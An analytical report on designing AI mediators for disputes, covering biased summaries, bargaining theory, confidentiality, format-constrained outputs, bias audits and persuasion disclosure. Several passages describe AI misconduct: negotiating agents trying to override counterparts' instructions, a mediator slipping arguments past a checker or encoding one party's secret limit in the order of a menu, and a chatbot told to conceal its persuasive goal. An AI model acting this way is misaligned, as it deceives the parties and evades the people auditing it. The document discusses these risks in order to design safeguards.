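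A summary can also be slanted when every fact in it is correct and nobody asked for a slant. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The summaries came either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to write as a historian and teacher, as a liberal or as a conservative. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

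| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o as historian and teacher | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o as liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o as conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

GPT-4o's ordinary summaries had about half the effect of its deliberately liberal ones. This effect was small, and it wasn't statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Because Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard, the result shows that the two sources influence readers differently but doesn't show which is slanted. Shu and colleagues tested opinions on only two events, though they found that GPT-4o used similar framing for a wide range of others.

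A shift of a tenth of a point would hardly matter to one resident, but if a mediator gives both towns the same summary, it shifts everyone who reads it in the same direction. Those shifts won't cancel out as individual misunderstandings might. Checking the summary's claims would not help, because GPT-4o's summaries were accurate.

### Whose views a summary leaves out

Minority opinions are easy to lose in a short summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports the largest test of this among the studies here. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion, then rated one of the summaries on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether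 it was suitable for making policy.

The researchers trained a small model to imitate these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models. Every model represented minority opinions less well than majority ones. The scores also depended on the order in which the summarising model received the opinions.

The scoring model is an imperfect substitute for people. Its scores correlated moderately with human ratings, at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. Its ranking of the five original models by how well they represented opinions had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. Picking a summariser by its score is therefore risky, but these figures give less reason to doubt a weakness that appeared in all 18 summarisers.

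Part of the gap may also come from proportion rather than bias. A summary that gives a view held by 10% of people a tenth of the space will describe it in less detail, and those people may feel less well represented. That may be acceptable in a public consultation. In the reservoir dispute, however, B's residents are a fifth of the voters but have half the power to refuse, so a summary in proportion to population would include too little for A's council about the objections most likely to prevent a deal.

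### Checking a summary against what people said

One safeguard is to link each sentence of the summary to the participants' own words, as Zaghouani proposes for drafts. The map that Fulay and colleagues built does this for individuals by letting users open the transcript and listen to the recording. If a summary calls a farmer "open to compromise", a reader can listen and judge whether he was. But a language model chose the excerpts, and as with cited studies, the reader can't see what it left out. Few people open links, judging by the chatbot users who checked fewer than one citation in ten.

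The software can also link each participant's statement to the summary sentence that covers it. Statements without a link would go on a list, and B's council could see if six of the ten on it came from its own residents. Software that matches texts by similarity will make mistakes, so somebody from each town would have to check the list. For a short consultation, the mediator could skip the summary and print the statements with their votes by town. The mediator then couldn't reword anything, though the order of the statements would still matter.

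Another safeguard is to ask people to approve what the system says about them. In Fulay and colleagues' system, users saw their own place on the map and could press a button to dispute it. The experiment did not test the button separately, so it doesn't show whether correction made the map more accurate or only made people trust it more. Even if all 100 residents approved accurate one-line summaries of their own opinions, the report could still open with X and put Y where few readers would notice it.

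It would be better for each town to approve the whole passage about its own residents before the other town reads it. B's council could object if the passage about B left out its farmers' main worry, but it could not rewrite the account of what A's residents want. As with drafts, asking for objections may work better than asking for approval.

A designer might have several models summarize what people said separately, then compare the summaries. Suppose each of three summaries has a 30% chance of leaving out a minority's main point. If their mistakes are independent, all three will leave it out only 2.7% of the time. If they leave it out for the same reason, such as its rarity, the chance that all three omit it stays close to 30%, and their agreement makes it look as if nothing important is missing.

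The evidence suggests that models share such mistakes. All 18 summarisers had the same weakness with minority opinions. On the Habermolt website, AI agents write opinions for their users. Low and colleagues found that agents hosted elsewhere, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, wrote opinions just as similar to each other as the site's own agents did (average similarity 0.747 and 0.745, where 1 is identical in direction). Fixing the models themselves is not reliable either. UC San Diego reports that its researchers tried 18 methods of reducing bias and invented content, and that none worked consistently. Some made the models less reliable in other ways.

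Summarising each town's input separately should help more than using a separate model for each town. If the mediator summarises what B's 20 residents said separately, their main objection is no longer a minority view in the text that the model reads. A minority view within B could still disappear from the summary, and two separate summaries won't show where the towns overlap. To find that overlap, the councils would have to go back to the votes on each statement.

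## Private information that a mediator carries or withholds

Maps and summaries help by showing people more than they knew, but a mediator can also help by withholding information. Parties often tell a mediator in confidence what they would not tell each other, such as the worst terms they would accept, and the mediator passes on only part of it. A mediator limited to presenting options and evidence could do this, since it doesn't require arguing for anything, but it conflicts with the safeguard of showing everything to everyone.

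### A price between two secret limits

Suppose town A owns a disused pumping station that town B wants to buy. A would sell for $40,000 or more and B would pay up to $60,000, so any price in between leaves both better off. (The prices below are in thousands.)

If a mediator showed both limits, B would offer 40 and A would demand 60, since each would know that the other could agree. They might still meet at 50, but neither has to concede first. A town would do even worse if the mediator revealed only that town's limit. For example, if B knew A's limit and hid its own, B could offer 41 and wait. Expecting this, neither town would tell the mediator its true limit.

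A mediator that doesn't disclose the parties' limits can say only that a deal is possible, or it can propose a price of 50. If B accepts, A learns that B would pay at least 50, but not that B would have paid 60.

A mediator that discloses only whether a deal exists still reveals too much if a town can ask repeatedly. Suppose town A knows only that the most town B would pay is between 0 and 100. A could report a limit of 50, see whether a deal exists, then change its report and ask again. Each answer halves the range, so after seven answers A would know B's limit to within 1. The mediator should therefore accept only one report from each town.

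### Why the parties misreport

Confidentiality doesn't ensure that the towns report their limits honestly. Suppose the mediator announces that it will propose the midpoint between the two limits whenever B's is at least as high as A's. If both towns report their true limits, 40 for A and 60 for B, the price is 50 and each gains 10. If A claims that its limit is 50, the price rises to 55 and A gains 15. But if A claims 55 and B claims 45, the mediator reports that no deal exists, and the towns lose a sale worth 20 to them together.

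In 1983, Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out what each side would claim under this rule. Suppose each town thinks the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In the best-known solution, A claims 25 plus two-thirds of its true limit, and B claims 8.3 plus two-thirds of its own. Neither can gain by changing its approach if the other doesn't. Here A would claim 51.7 and B would claim 48.3, so they would miss the deal. With these strategies, towns trade only if their true limits are at least 25 apart.

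Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in the same year that no rule can remove the problem when each side alone knows its limit and the possible limits overlap. Under those conditions, no procedure can complete every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy while also making honesty each side's best policy and leaving both sides at least as well off as they would expect to be without the procedure. In the example with limits from 0 to 100, the midpoint rule captures about 84% of the possible gains, and they showed that no other procedure without a subsidy can do better on average.

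A mediator can easily remove any reason to lie by fixing the price at 50 before hearing from anyone, because neither town can then change the price. A and B would trade, but a seller with a limit of 20 and a buyer with a limit of 45 would not. This rule captures 75% of the possible gains, so a designer who chose it would give up about nine percentage points.

The theorem assumes that both sides know from the start what a settlement is worth to them. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) drop that assumption. Their mediator meets the parties privately in turn, proposing terms and helping each one gradually discover what settling is worth to it. They show that this always allows an efficient settlement, while a procedure without such steps does not. But helping a party discover what it wants also gives the mediator an opportunity to steer it.

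### Hiding who is weak

In some disputes, a party privately knows how well it would do if the talks failed. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies two states that can divide a prize or fight over it. Each state privately knows whether it is strong or weak.

In an example that fits their model, the prize is worth 100, but war destroys a fifth of it. Two equally matched states would expect 40 each from a war, while a strong state would expect 70 against a weak one, which would expect 10. Each state has a 60% chance of being strong. An equal split won't satisfy a strong state that knows its opponent is weak, and a weak state would like to appear strong.

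The mediator hears from each state in private. It then either proposes a split to both or quits, in which case they fight. This rule gives the best chance of peace:

| What the states report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70 for the strong state and 30 for the weak one two-thirds of the time, and 50 each otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50 each 44% of the time, and quits otherwise |

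Under this rule, a strong state that is offered 50 knows only that there is a one-third chance its opponent is weak. War would bring it 50 on average (a third of 70 plus two-thirds of 40), so it has no reason to fight. If it knew that its opponent was weak, it would fight for 70.

The mediator has to quit sometimes to discourage lying. A weak state that claims to be strong may face a state that really is strong, and it gets 10 if the mediator then quits. Here, a weak state gets 42 on average whether it lies or tells the truth.

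Under this rule, the states avoid war in 80% of cases. Hörner and colleagues' main result is that an arbitrator who could impose terms would do no better. With the same numbers, their formulas give a 70% chance of peace if the states announce their strength directly to each other, and at most 40% if they exchange no information.

A strong state knows the rule beforehand and gets 52 on average, the same as it would expect from war. It still sometimes accepts terms that it would refuse if it knew the truth, which sounds like manipulation. The most effective mediator in this model is a restricted one, since it never argues and sends only a proposed split or notice that it is quitting.

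The result depends on the mediator's willingness to quit. When both states claim to be strong, the mediator could propose an equal split, and both would accept. But if it did so every time, weak states could claim to be strong at no risk. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks.

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, had already objected that the mediators in earlier models of this kind were automatons, whereas a real mediator wants to prevent conflict and wouldn't deliberately risk one. This objection is weaker for software, which could follow a rule that sometimes requires risking conflict, as long as its operator couldn't override it. But a language model trained to produce as many agreements as possible would have the same problem as a human mediator, because following the rule would sometimes mean risking an agreement.

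People may not behave as the theory predicts, even when the software follows it. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), pairs of people played a game like this one, sending messages about their strength either to each other or to a mediator. They were more honest with the mediator, but peace was no more common, even when the mediator was a computer following the optimal rule, because small departures from honesty were enough to cancel the advantage.

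### When a go-between adds nothing

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, reach a nearly opposite conclusion. In their example, one country makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for part of a prize worth 100. That country has a 40% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost it 10. War would cost its opponent either 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only the opponent knows which.

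Demanding 50 is safe, because an opponent with low costs would also expect 50 from war. If the country demands 90, an opponent with high costs accepts and one with low costs fights. Demanding 90 yields 60 on average (half of 90 plus half of the 30 the country expects from war), so the country demands 90, and war follows half the time.

A mediator can't prevent this by carrying messages. If it passes on what the opponent tells it, an opponent with high costs will claim to have low ones to face a demand for 50 instead of 90. If it passes on nothing, the first country knows no more than before and demands 90. Fey and Ramsay prove that such a mediator can never reach an outcome that the two countries couldn't reach by talking directly, whatever the mediator wants and however many private meetings it has. They assume the mediator knows only what the countries tell it, can't reward or punish them,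 and can't stop either from rejecting the final terms.

The two results differ because they involve different kinds of private information. In Fey and Ramsay's model, each country privately knows its own cost of war, which doesn't affect what its opponent would gain by fighting. In the model of strong and weak states, an opponent that discovers a state's weakness has more to gain from war, so concealing that weakness helps to prevent war.

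The sale of the pumping station is closer to Fey and Ramsay's model, because A's limit doesn't change what the station is worth to B. They cite an earlier proof of a similar result for a buyer and a seller who submit sealed bids. In theory, then, the towns could manage without a mediator. But in the direct talks in Fey and Ramsay's proof, both countries announce their secrets, a joint lottery selects what each should do next, and they go to war if either does anything else. Few town councils would reveal their limits on that basis, so a mediator could still help in practice. A mediator can also make talks possible between parties that can't meet directly, such as countries without embassies in each other's capitals.

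Fey and Ramsay reanalysed a dataset of 688 international disputes and found that mediators who acted only as go-betweens had no statistically significant effect on whether a dispute ended. The estimate is imprecise and is compatible with anything from 40% lower odds of an ending to about 3.6 times the odds. They also cite a study by Savun in which the predicted chance of success was 39.7% for mediators with a great deal of independent information and 1.4% for those with none. Savun measured information by diplomatic, trade and alliance ties, which can also give a mediator leverage, so information may not explain the whole difference.

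Their example of a well-informed mediator is Robert Gates, who in 1990 shared American intelligence and war-gaming results with India and Pakistan to show that neither would benefit from a war. An AI mediator can similarly bring cited evidence about pipelines, but it can't look up how long the mayor of town B is prepared to hold out, so it depends on what she chooses to tell it.

### Why a neutral warning may not be believed

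Independent information is useful only if the parties believe the mediator. In Kydd's model, one side has to decide how much to concede to an opponent that may be willing to fight. The mediator has some information about the opponent, which may be wrong, and shares it with the first side.

A neutral mediator that only wants to prevent war will always tell the side considering a concession that its opponent is ready to fight, because this warning produces a larger concession. That side knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator that favours that side also wants the concession to be small, so it would say if it thought the opponent was bluffing, and its warning is therefore worth believing. But a mediator that is too biased will hide a real threat to avoid any concession at all.

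Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and the Argentine ruler didn't believe it. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, where the Russians warned Slobodan Milosevic of a NATO ground invasion. Russia was sympathetic to Serbia, and Milosevic gave in. These cases don't test the theory. NATO had also been bombing Serbia for months, and Kydd cites a dissenting view that the threat of invasion was not important.

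A mediator that favours the listener isn't more credible for every kind of message. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd finds that a mediator trying to build trust between two sides is ineffective if it is biased toward one of them or cares only about cooperation. A reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues report evidence for the earlier argument about bias, but also identify several ways unbiased mediators can become credible.

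An AI mediator that earns its developer a fee for each settlement would resemble Kydd's neutral mediator. If it told town A that town B was about to walk out, A would have good reason to ignore the warning. By Kydd's reasoning, a restricted mediator therefore loses little by being unable to send such warnings. A company whose mediator handles thousands of disputes has a reputation to protect, but only if people can find out when the mediator has lied, and confidentiality makes that harder.

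### Private interviews by an AI system

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, by Bergen and Kraus, describes an AI system that collects confidential information from the parties for a human mediator before the joint session. Mediators often skip this stage. In a survey cited in the paper, 34% of mediators in civil cases and 61% in family cases had no substantive discussions with the parties before the first session.

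The system uses GPT-4o in four roles. One module estimates what the party wants, one conducts the interview, one checks each message before the party sees it, and one writes a report for the human mediator. The interviewer may ask questions but not suggest outcomes, so it matches the second design on the ladder, conversation without advocacy. The checker rejects messages with more than three sentences or more than one question.

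Students preparing for the roommate quarrel rated themselves from 1 to 5 before and after the interview. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Measure | First AI version | Professional mediator | Revised AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | 2.80 to 3.47* | 3.09 to 3.73* | 3.00 to 3.41 |
| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone | 3.27 to 4.07* | 3.18 to 3.91* | 3.68 to 4.09 |
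| Confidence in negotiating | 3.53 to 3.87 | 2.91 to 3.82* | 3.68 to 4.41* |

These results suggest that an AI interview can make people feel about as well prepared as a professional's can, but groups of about 20 people are too small to establish it. Neither the professionals nor the first version made students significantly more ready to see the other side's point of view. The experiments ended before any joint session, so they don't show whether the preparation led to better agreements.

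The revised version affirmed students' views less often, and the rise in trust with it was small enough to be chance. Bergen and Kraus suggest that less affirmation may reduce rapport. If people confide more in a mediator that flatters them, a more honest one might learn less, but the experiments didn't measure this. They also didn't test misreporting, since the students had no money at stake and little reason to hide what they wanted.

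The interviewer knows nothing about the other parties, so it can't reveal their secrets or find trades that depend on what they want. The human mediator, who may receive a report on every party, has to find those trades. Bergen and Kraus warn that a report could misrepresent someone's interests. A party should therefore be able to correct the report on it and mark what the mediator may pass on.

The system's instructions also bar it from mentioning that it is an AI when it introduces itself, but require it to admit this if asked. People decide what to confide partly based on who is listening, so a real service should disclose at the start that it is software and who will read the report.

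### What each side can check

A party that can't see what the mediator tells the other side can't catch it lying. Suppose the mediator favours town A. It tells B in private that A will take no less than 58 for the pumping station, and B, whose limit is 60, pays 58. A's real limit was 40, but B has no way to find out.

A transparency rule would prevent this by letting A and B read every message. The World Trade Organization's settlement procedure, as Hörner and colleagues describe it, requires all communications among the disputants to be fully transparent. But if the two states in their model could read each other's reports, mediation would work no better than direct talks, and the chance of peace would fall from 80% to 70%. Confidentiality avoids that loss, but it also protects a dishonest mediator from being found out.

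A designer can avoid part of this conflict by making evidence public and keeping confidences private. Studies of the pipeline's safety are just as useful when they are public, and publishing them makes it harder for the mediator to select them unfairly. A town's negotiating limit, however, stops being useful to that town once the other side knows it. Some information is both evidence and a confidence, such as a survey of B's wells, which measures the water supply but also shows how long B can hold out.

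Based on the models, some compromises may be possible for the confidential part, but they are untested here. One is to limit the mediator to a fixed set of messages, such as "a deal exists", "no deal exists" and a proposed price. The mediator could then no longer invent a minimum price for A. It could still propose 58 unless the towns agreed beforehand on a formula such as the midpoint, but such a formula would give them a reason to misreport. The mediator's questions would also have to come from a fixed list, because B learns something about A from being asked "Would you consider 58?"

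Another compromise is to keep the parties' reports private but send every proposal to both sides at the same time, so that the mediator can't tell them different stories. This does no harm in Hörner and colleagues' model, because both states see the proposed split anyway. A rule that revealed both parties' reports would also treat them equally, but it would be much less useful. The towns would go back to haggling between 40 and 60, and a weak state would lose far more than a strong one by revealing how strong it is.

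Software can keep an exact record of every conversation, which a human mediator rarely does, so the parties could also have an independent auditor check the private records after they settle. The auditor should report only whether the mediator followed the rules. If the audit revealed that B would have paid 60, A would ask for more next time, and B, expecting this, would be less honest now.

Some of the mediator's decisions in Hörner and colleagues' model are random, and an auditor can't tell from one case whether a draw was fair. A device from Fey and Ramsay's proof could help. Each state picks a number between 0 and 1 and gives it to the mediator in a sealed record. The mediator adds the two numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. The result is random if at least one state picks its number at random. The auditor can check that the mediator used this result. The states must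 not see each other's numbers, because a strong state that knew the draw could sometimes work out that its opponent was weak.

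## Making a mediator keep to its format, and the influence that remains

A fixed set of messages protects the two towns only if the mediator can't send anything else. Language models write free text unless something stops them, and designers can prevent this in several ways.

| Method | What it guarantees | How argument can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Nothing | The model ignores or misreads it |
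| Training | Nothing, though lapses become rarer | A party talks the model out of the format |
| Template with typed fields | Software can reject output of the wrong shape | Any field that accepts text |
| Decoding that permits only valid output | The right shape, if the software works properly | Any field that accepts text |
| Wording assembled by ordinary software | No sentence that people haven't written in advance | Wording that already favours one side |
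| Separate checker | Nothing, though it catches some arguments | Arguments that the checker doesn't recognise |

### From asking to forcing

The easiest way to keep a mediator to its format is to write "List three deals and don't argue for any of them" in the model's instructions. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a small model followed instructions to fill in forms, using a collection of about 9,600 templates in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing forms. A template can require the field "water share" to hold a whole number from 0 to 100, or the field "deal" to hold P, Q, R or S. Given only instructions and two examples, the model produced valid output for 90% of the templates in its best set and 13% in its worst, where templates have between 100 and 500 fields.

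A mediator's form would be much shorter, and larger models do better. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with a template in their instructions. On 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, the median model's output fitted the template 97.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4's 99.97%. On 115 questions about meeting transcripts, GPT-5.4's rate was 87%. Mediations also produce long transcripts, so 87% may be the better guide.

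Nobody tried to break the format in either test, but a party to a mediation has a reason to try. The mayor of town B might type, "Forget the form and tell me which deal you'd take." *AI and Mediation*, McLaughlin's presentation for the United Nations trade law commission (UNCITRAL), mentions a study of more than 180,000 negotiations by AI agents. Some agents tried to override their counterpart's instructions, and agents revealed their bottom line when asked.

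Constrained decoding is stricter because it acts while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a score. Before the model picks one, separate software blocks every token that would make the output invalid. When the model reaches the field "deal", only P, Q, R and S remain, so it can't write "I recommend" there. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported a perfect score for a new model with this method, compared with less than 40% for an older model. The new model had also received extra training on templates, so the method doesn't account for the whole difference.

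How reliably constrained decoding enforces a format depends on the software, although *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) describes it as guaranteeing full compliance by construction. Geng and colleagues tested several constrained decoding programs on the 45 groups of features in JSON Schema's official test suite. XGrammar let invalid output through at least once in 38 of the groups, and Guidance did so in one. OpenAI's system was reliable partly because it refused most complicated templates. These results date from January 2025, and the programs have probably improved since.

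Singh and colleagues also tried having the providers enforce the template on the meeting transcripts. Compliance rose from 86% to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4, a drop they don't explain. An enforced format can fail, for example, when the answer reaches its length limit before the form is complete. To guard against such failures, a designer can have a second program compare each form with the template and withhold any that don't fit, which would cause a delay but keep stray text from reaching the parties.

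### Argument inside a valid form

A form can be valid and still contain wrong values. In the same benchmark, no model got more than 83.0% of the individual values right, even on the Wikipedia passages. In one case, a meeting transcript gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, and a model entered 25 to 35. The scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as an error where the answer key had "American". The researchers also work for a company with its own model in the comparison, although that model didn't come first. Still, the template would accept $9 million for the pipeline even if the correct figure were $4 million.

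A valid form can also contain an argument, because a text field accepts any text. Both benchmarks used templates with a "reasoning" field, which could hold an entire speech in favour of deal P. Designers have a good reason to include such a field. An earlier study had found that strict formats made models reason less well, but when Geng and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before a constrained answer, the best program raised the model's accuracy by about three points on each of three tasks. A mediator can have the same field as long as the software never shows it to the parties.

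Smaller text fields also let the mediator argue for a deal. It could label deal Q "the fair split", or write that a deal "secures town B's future for $4 million" instead of "costs town B $4 million". Follow-up questions are harder to handle. If B's mayor asks why Q is ranked first, a free-text answer is likely to be an argument for Q. The mediator could instead choose from answers written in advance, such as "The published rule ranks deals by the product of the two towns' gains", and pass other questions to a person.

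The surest way to exclude argument is to show the parties none of the model's own wording. The model returns only a code, such as "Q, P, R", and ordinary software looks up descriptions that both towns have approved. The towns must check those descriptions for slant, but only once. However, the mediator can offer only deals that somebody has already described. Leaving blanks for numbers in the descriptions, as in "Town A receives __% of the water", lets the mediator offer more deals without adding any words of its own.

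If the mediator must still write some free text, another model can read each message and reject any that contain an argument. Suppose this checker misses 5% of arguments, and the software asks for a new draft after every rejection. A mediator that argued in every draft would have a better than even chance of getting an argument through within 14 drafts. To prevent this, the software should send a standard message after the first or second rejection.

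### How much a menu can carry

Information theory offers a way to compare these formats by how many bits a message can carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a message can carry up to 3 bits in a format with 8 possible messages and up to 10 bits in one with 1,024.

Suppose the mediator picks three deals from a list of 20 and ranks them. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible menus, so each menu carries just under 13 bits (2¹³ is 8,192). A 300-word message has about 1,800 characters, including spaces. Because English is predictable, a common rough estimate is one bit per character, which gives the message about 1,800 bits, or as much as 141 menus.

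Small changes to the format make a large difference to its capacity:

| Format | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|
| All 20 deals, in an order fixed beforehand | 0 bits |
| Three of 20 deals, in an order fixed beforehand | 10 bits |
| Three of 20 deals, in any order | 13 bits |
| The same, with a ten-word label for each deal | 190 bits |
| A message of 300 words | 1,800 bits |

The labels carry about 14 times as much information as the menu of deals they describe, so a designer who restricts the deals but leaves the labels open does little to limit the mediator's influence.

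A low capacity limits how closely the mediator can tailor its output. An unrestricted mediator could write a different message to each of 100,000 people, but with only 6,840 menus, about 15 people on average would get the same one. However, tailoring added little to persuasion in the 2025 experiments with British adults, so limiting it may not remove much influence.

The limit does little to protect secrets. Town B's highest price for the pumping station, to the nearest thousand dollars between 0 and $100,000, can be encoded in less than seven bits. A menu could encode it in the order of the deals, and town A could read it if A's software had the code. Fixing the order in advance doesn't fully solve this, because the choice of which deals to list still carries ten bits.

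A low capacity doesn't limit harm either, because capacity depends only on how many different messages the mediator can send, not on how they affect the parties. In the reservoir dispute, choosing between a menu that lists only P and one that lists only R takes a single bit, but it moves 30 points from one town to the other.

Much smaller effects can add up over many cases. Suppose a housing service uses the mediator in 10,000 disputes between landlords and tenants, and the parties always accept the deal listed first. In each dispute, two deals score equally under the published rule, but one is worth $1,000 more to the landlord and $1,000 less to the tenant. An unbiased mediator would list the landlord's preferred deal first half the time. If the mediator listed that deal first 52% of the time instead, 200 disputes would end differently and tenants would lose $200,000 in total, though no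 single tenant would see anything odd.

### Looking for a lean

An auditor can test a mediator for bias by changing its input and checking how the menu of options changes. A restricted format makes this easier because software can compare two menus exactly, whereas a person has to judge whether two 300-word messages favour the same side. There seem to be no published results for restricted mediators, so the examples below use invented numbers.

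The simplest test is to swap the parties' names. The auditor switches A and B throughout the reservoir file, so that the upstream town is now B, and runs the mediator again. Since only the names have changed, the menu should list the same deals in the same order, with the names switched. If the upstream town's preferred deal comes first only when that town is called A, the name may have affected the order.

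It may also have been chance, because many models give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to run each version repeatedly. Suppose the upstream town's favourite comes first in six of ten runs under one name and four of ten under the other. If the name made no difference and each order were equally likely, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time. A gap of 30 of 50 runs against 20 of 50, or larger, would appear only about 6% of the time.

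Repeating the runs can't reveal a bias that never varies. A mediator that puts P first in all 100 runs looks reliable, but it may favour town A every time. Swapping names misses any bias that follows something other than the name, such as a party's wealth or how well it writes. McLaughlin cites Hasija and Castillo's study of 24,000 negotiation episodes, in which buyers had an 18.6% advantage over suppliers in the share of the gains they captured, apparently because of the role alone. That study involved no mediator, but a mediator could have a similar bias toward one role. Swapping two companies' names would not expose it, because their roles would stay the same. An auditor could swap the roles in an invented dispute where both sides have equally strong positions, but real disputes are seldom that symmetrical.

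Comparing independent models can catch an omission. If the mediator leaves out Q and two models from other developers include it, the towns have good reason to ask why. The comparison fails when the models share a bias, as the 18 summarisers did with minority opinions. McLaughlin also cites research in which every GPT model from 2020 to 2024 defaulted to Western, English-speaking values. Other research he cites found a Western bias even in models trained only on Arabic. Three models could therefore propose the same settlement for a family dispute because they share the same mistaken assumptions about the family.

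The remaining test is to collect results from many cases and see who tends to gain. An auditor would need about 4,900 disputes to have an 80% chance of detecting the 52% lean towards landlords at the usual 5% significance level. Even a clear lean would be hard to interpret, since landlords might have had the stronger claims. And if somebody had rigged the mediator for the reservoir dispute alone, there would be no pattern across cases. Auditors can reduce that risk by testing copies of the actual file, mixed in with real cases so that the system can't easily recognise a test.

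### Whether people lower their guard

How much the remaining influence matters also depends on how suspicious the parties are. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, for example on rent control or trade deficits. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to change their mind while remaining truthful. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version added details of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's political ties and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

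Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (range 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced it by 23%. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more.

Most of the effect survived the warning, so a warning alone is a weak defence. The warning also made people less willing to accept what most experts believe. If town A told town B's residents that the mediator was biased, those residents might reject accurate figures about their wells along with any slanted claims.

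Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested disclosure with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with the chatbot. One group saw no label, one saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and one saw that label along with the chatbot's actual instructions. These included the position it would argue for, its method of using facts and evidence, and an order to conceal its goal.

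| What people saw | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably failed because at least 98% of every group, including those who saw no label, already knew they had talked with a chatbot. Disclosing the purpose and instructions cut the persuasive effect roughly in half. Since the card revealed several things at once, the experiment can't show whether the purpose, the method or the order to conceal it mattered most. The researchers also chose policies on which people had been relatively easy to persuade, and they warn that the disclosure might lose its effect as people get used to it.

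Both experiments suggest that people resist more when they suspect an attempt to sway them. A table or menu doesn't look like such an attempt, so its neutral appearance could strengthen whatever influence remains in it. This is an inference, since neither experiment used a menu and both made people more suspicious than usual. People may already treat an ordinary chatbot as neutral, in which case a plain table wouldn't lower their resistance any further. Even if the inference is right, a trusted menu could still influence people less than a distrusted chatbot.

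An experiment could settle this. Researchers would show everyone the same three deals in the same order, but tell half of them that a neutral mediator had chosen the list and the other half that town A's consultant had. They would then compare how many people in each group picked the deal at the top. They could also record how many asked for a deal that wasn't on the list, since people who distrust a list have nobody to argue with and may ask for another option instead.

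Until someone runs that experiment, it is safer to disclose more than that the mediator is an AI system. Each menu could state who pays for the mediator, what rule it used to pick the deals and how many it left out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that disclosures depend on what the operator chooses to report, so they argue for making them binding and open to audit. Disclosure also can't cover a bias that the operator doesn't know about.

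### Preparation or intervention

The European Union's AI Act makes a distinction similar to the restriction, placing its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help a court to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and those used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques has applied since February 2025.

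Most AI mediators would probably escape the EU AI Act's high-risk label, whether or not they argue. AI used in alternative dispute resolution counts as high-risk only when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) interprets the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 to mean that arbitration will usually qualify and mediation typically won't, because the outcome of a mediation doesn't in itself bind the parties. But national law decides the question, and some cases would be hard to classify. In Sankary's lease dispute, for instance, both sides had promised to accept a figure from ChatGPT that they hadn't seen if they couldn't agree.

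A system in the high-risk category can still be exempt if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for someone else's assessment. The law firm Cuatrecasas says the Commission wants these exemptions read narrowly. They also don't apply to systems that profile individuals, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. The profiling rule could matter for an AI divorce mediator that estimates the least each spouse would accept.

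Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system that shows rescuers casualties' locations and body temperatures qualifies for the exception, because it arranges existing facts without evaluating them to decide who gets help first. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* applies similar reasoning to courts. A system that only extracts and groups the facts of similar cases could be exempt. If it also searches for earlier decisions and suggests text for the judgment, the whole system is high-risk, because its combined output may materially influence the result.

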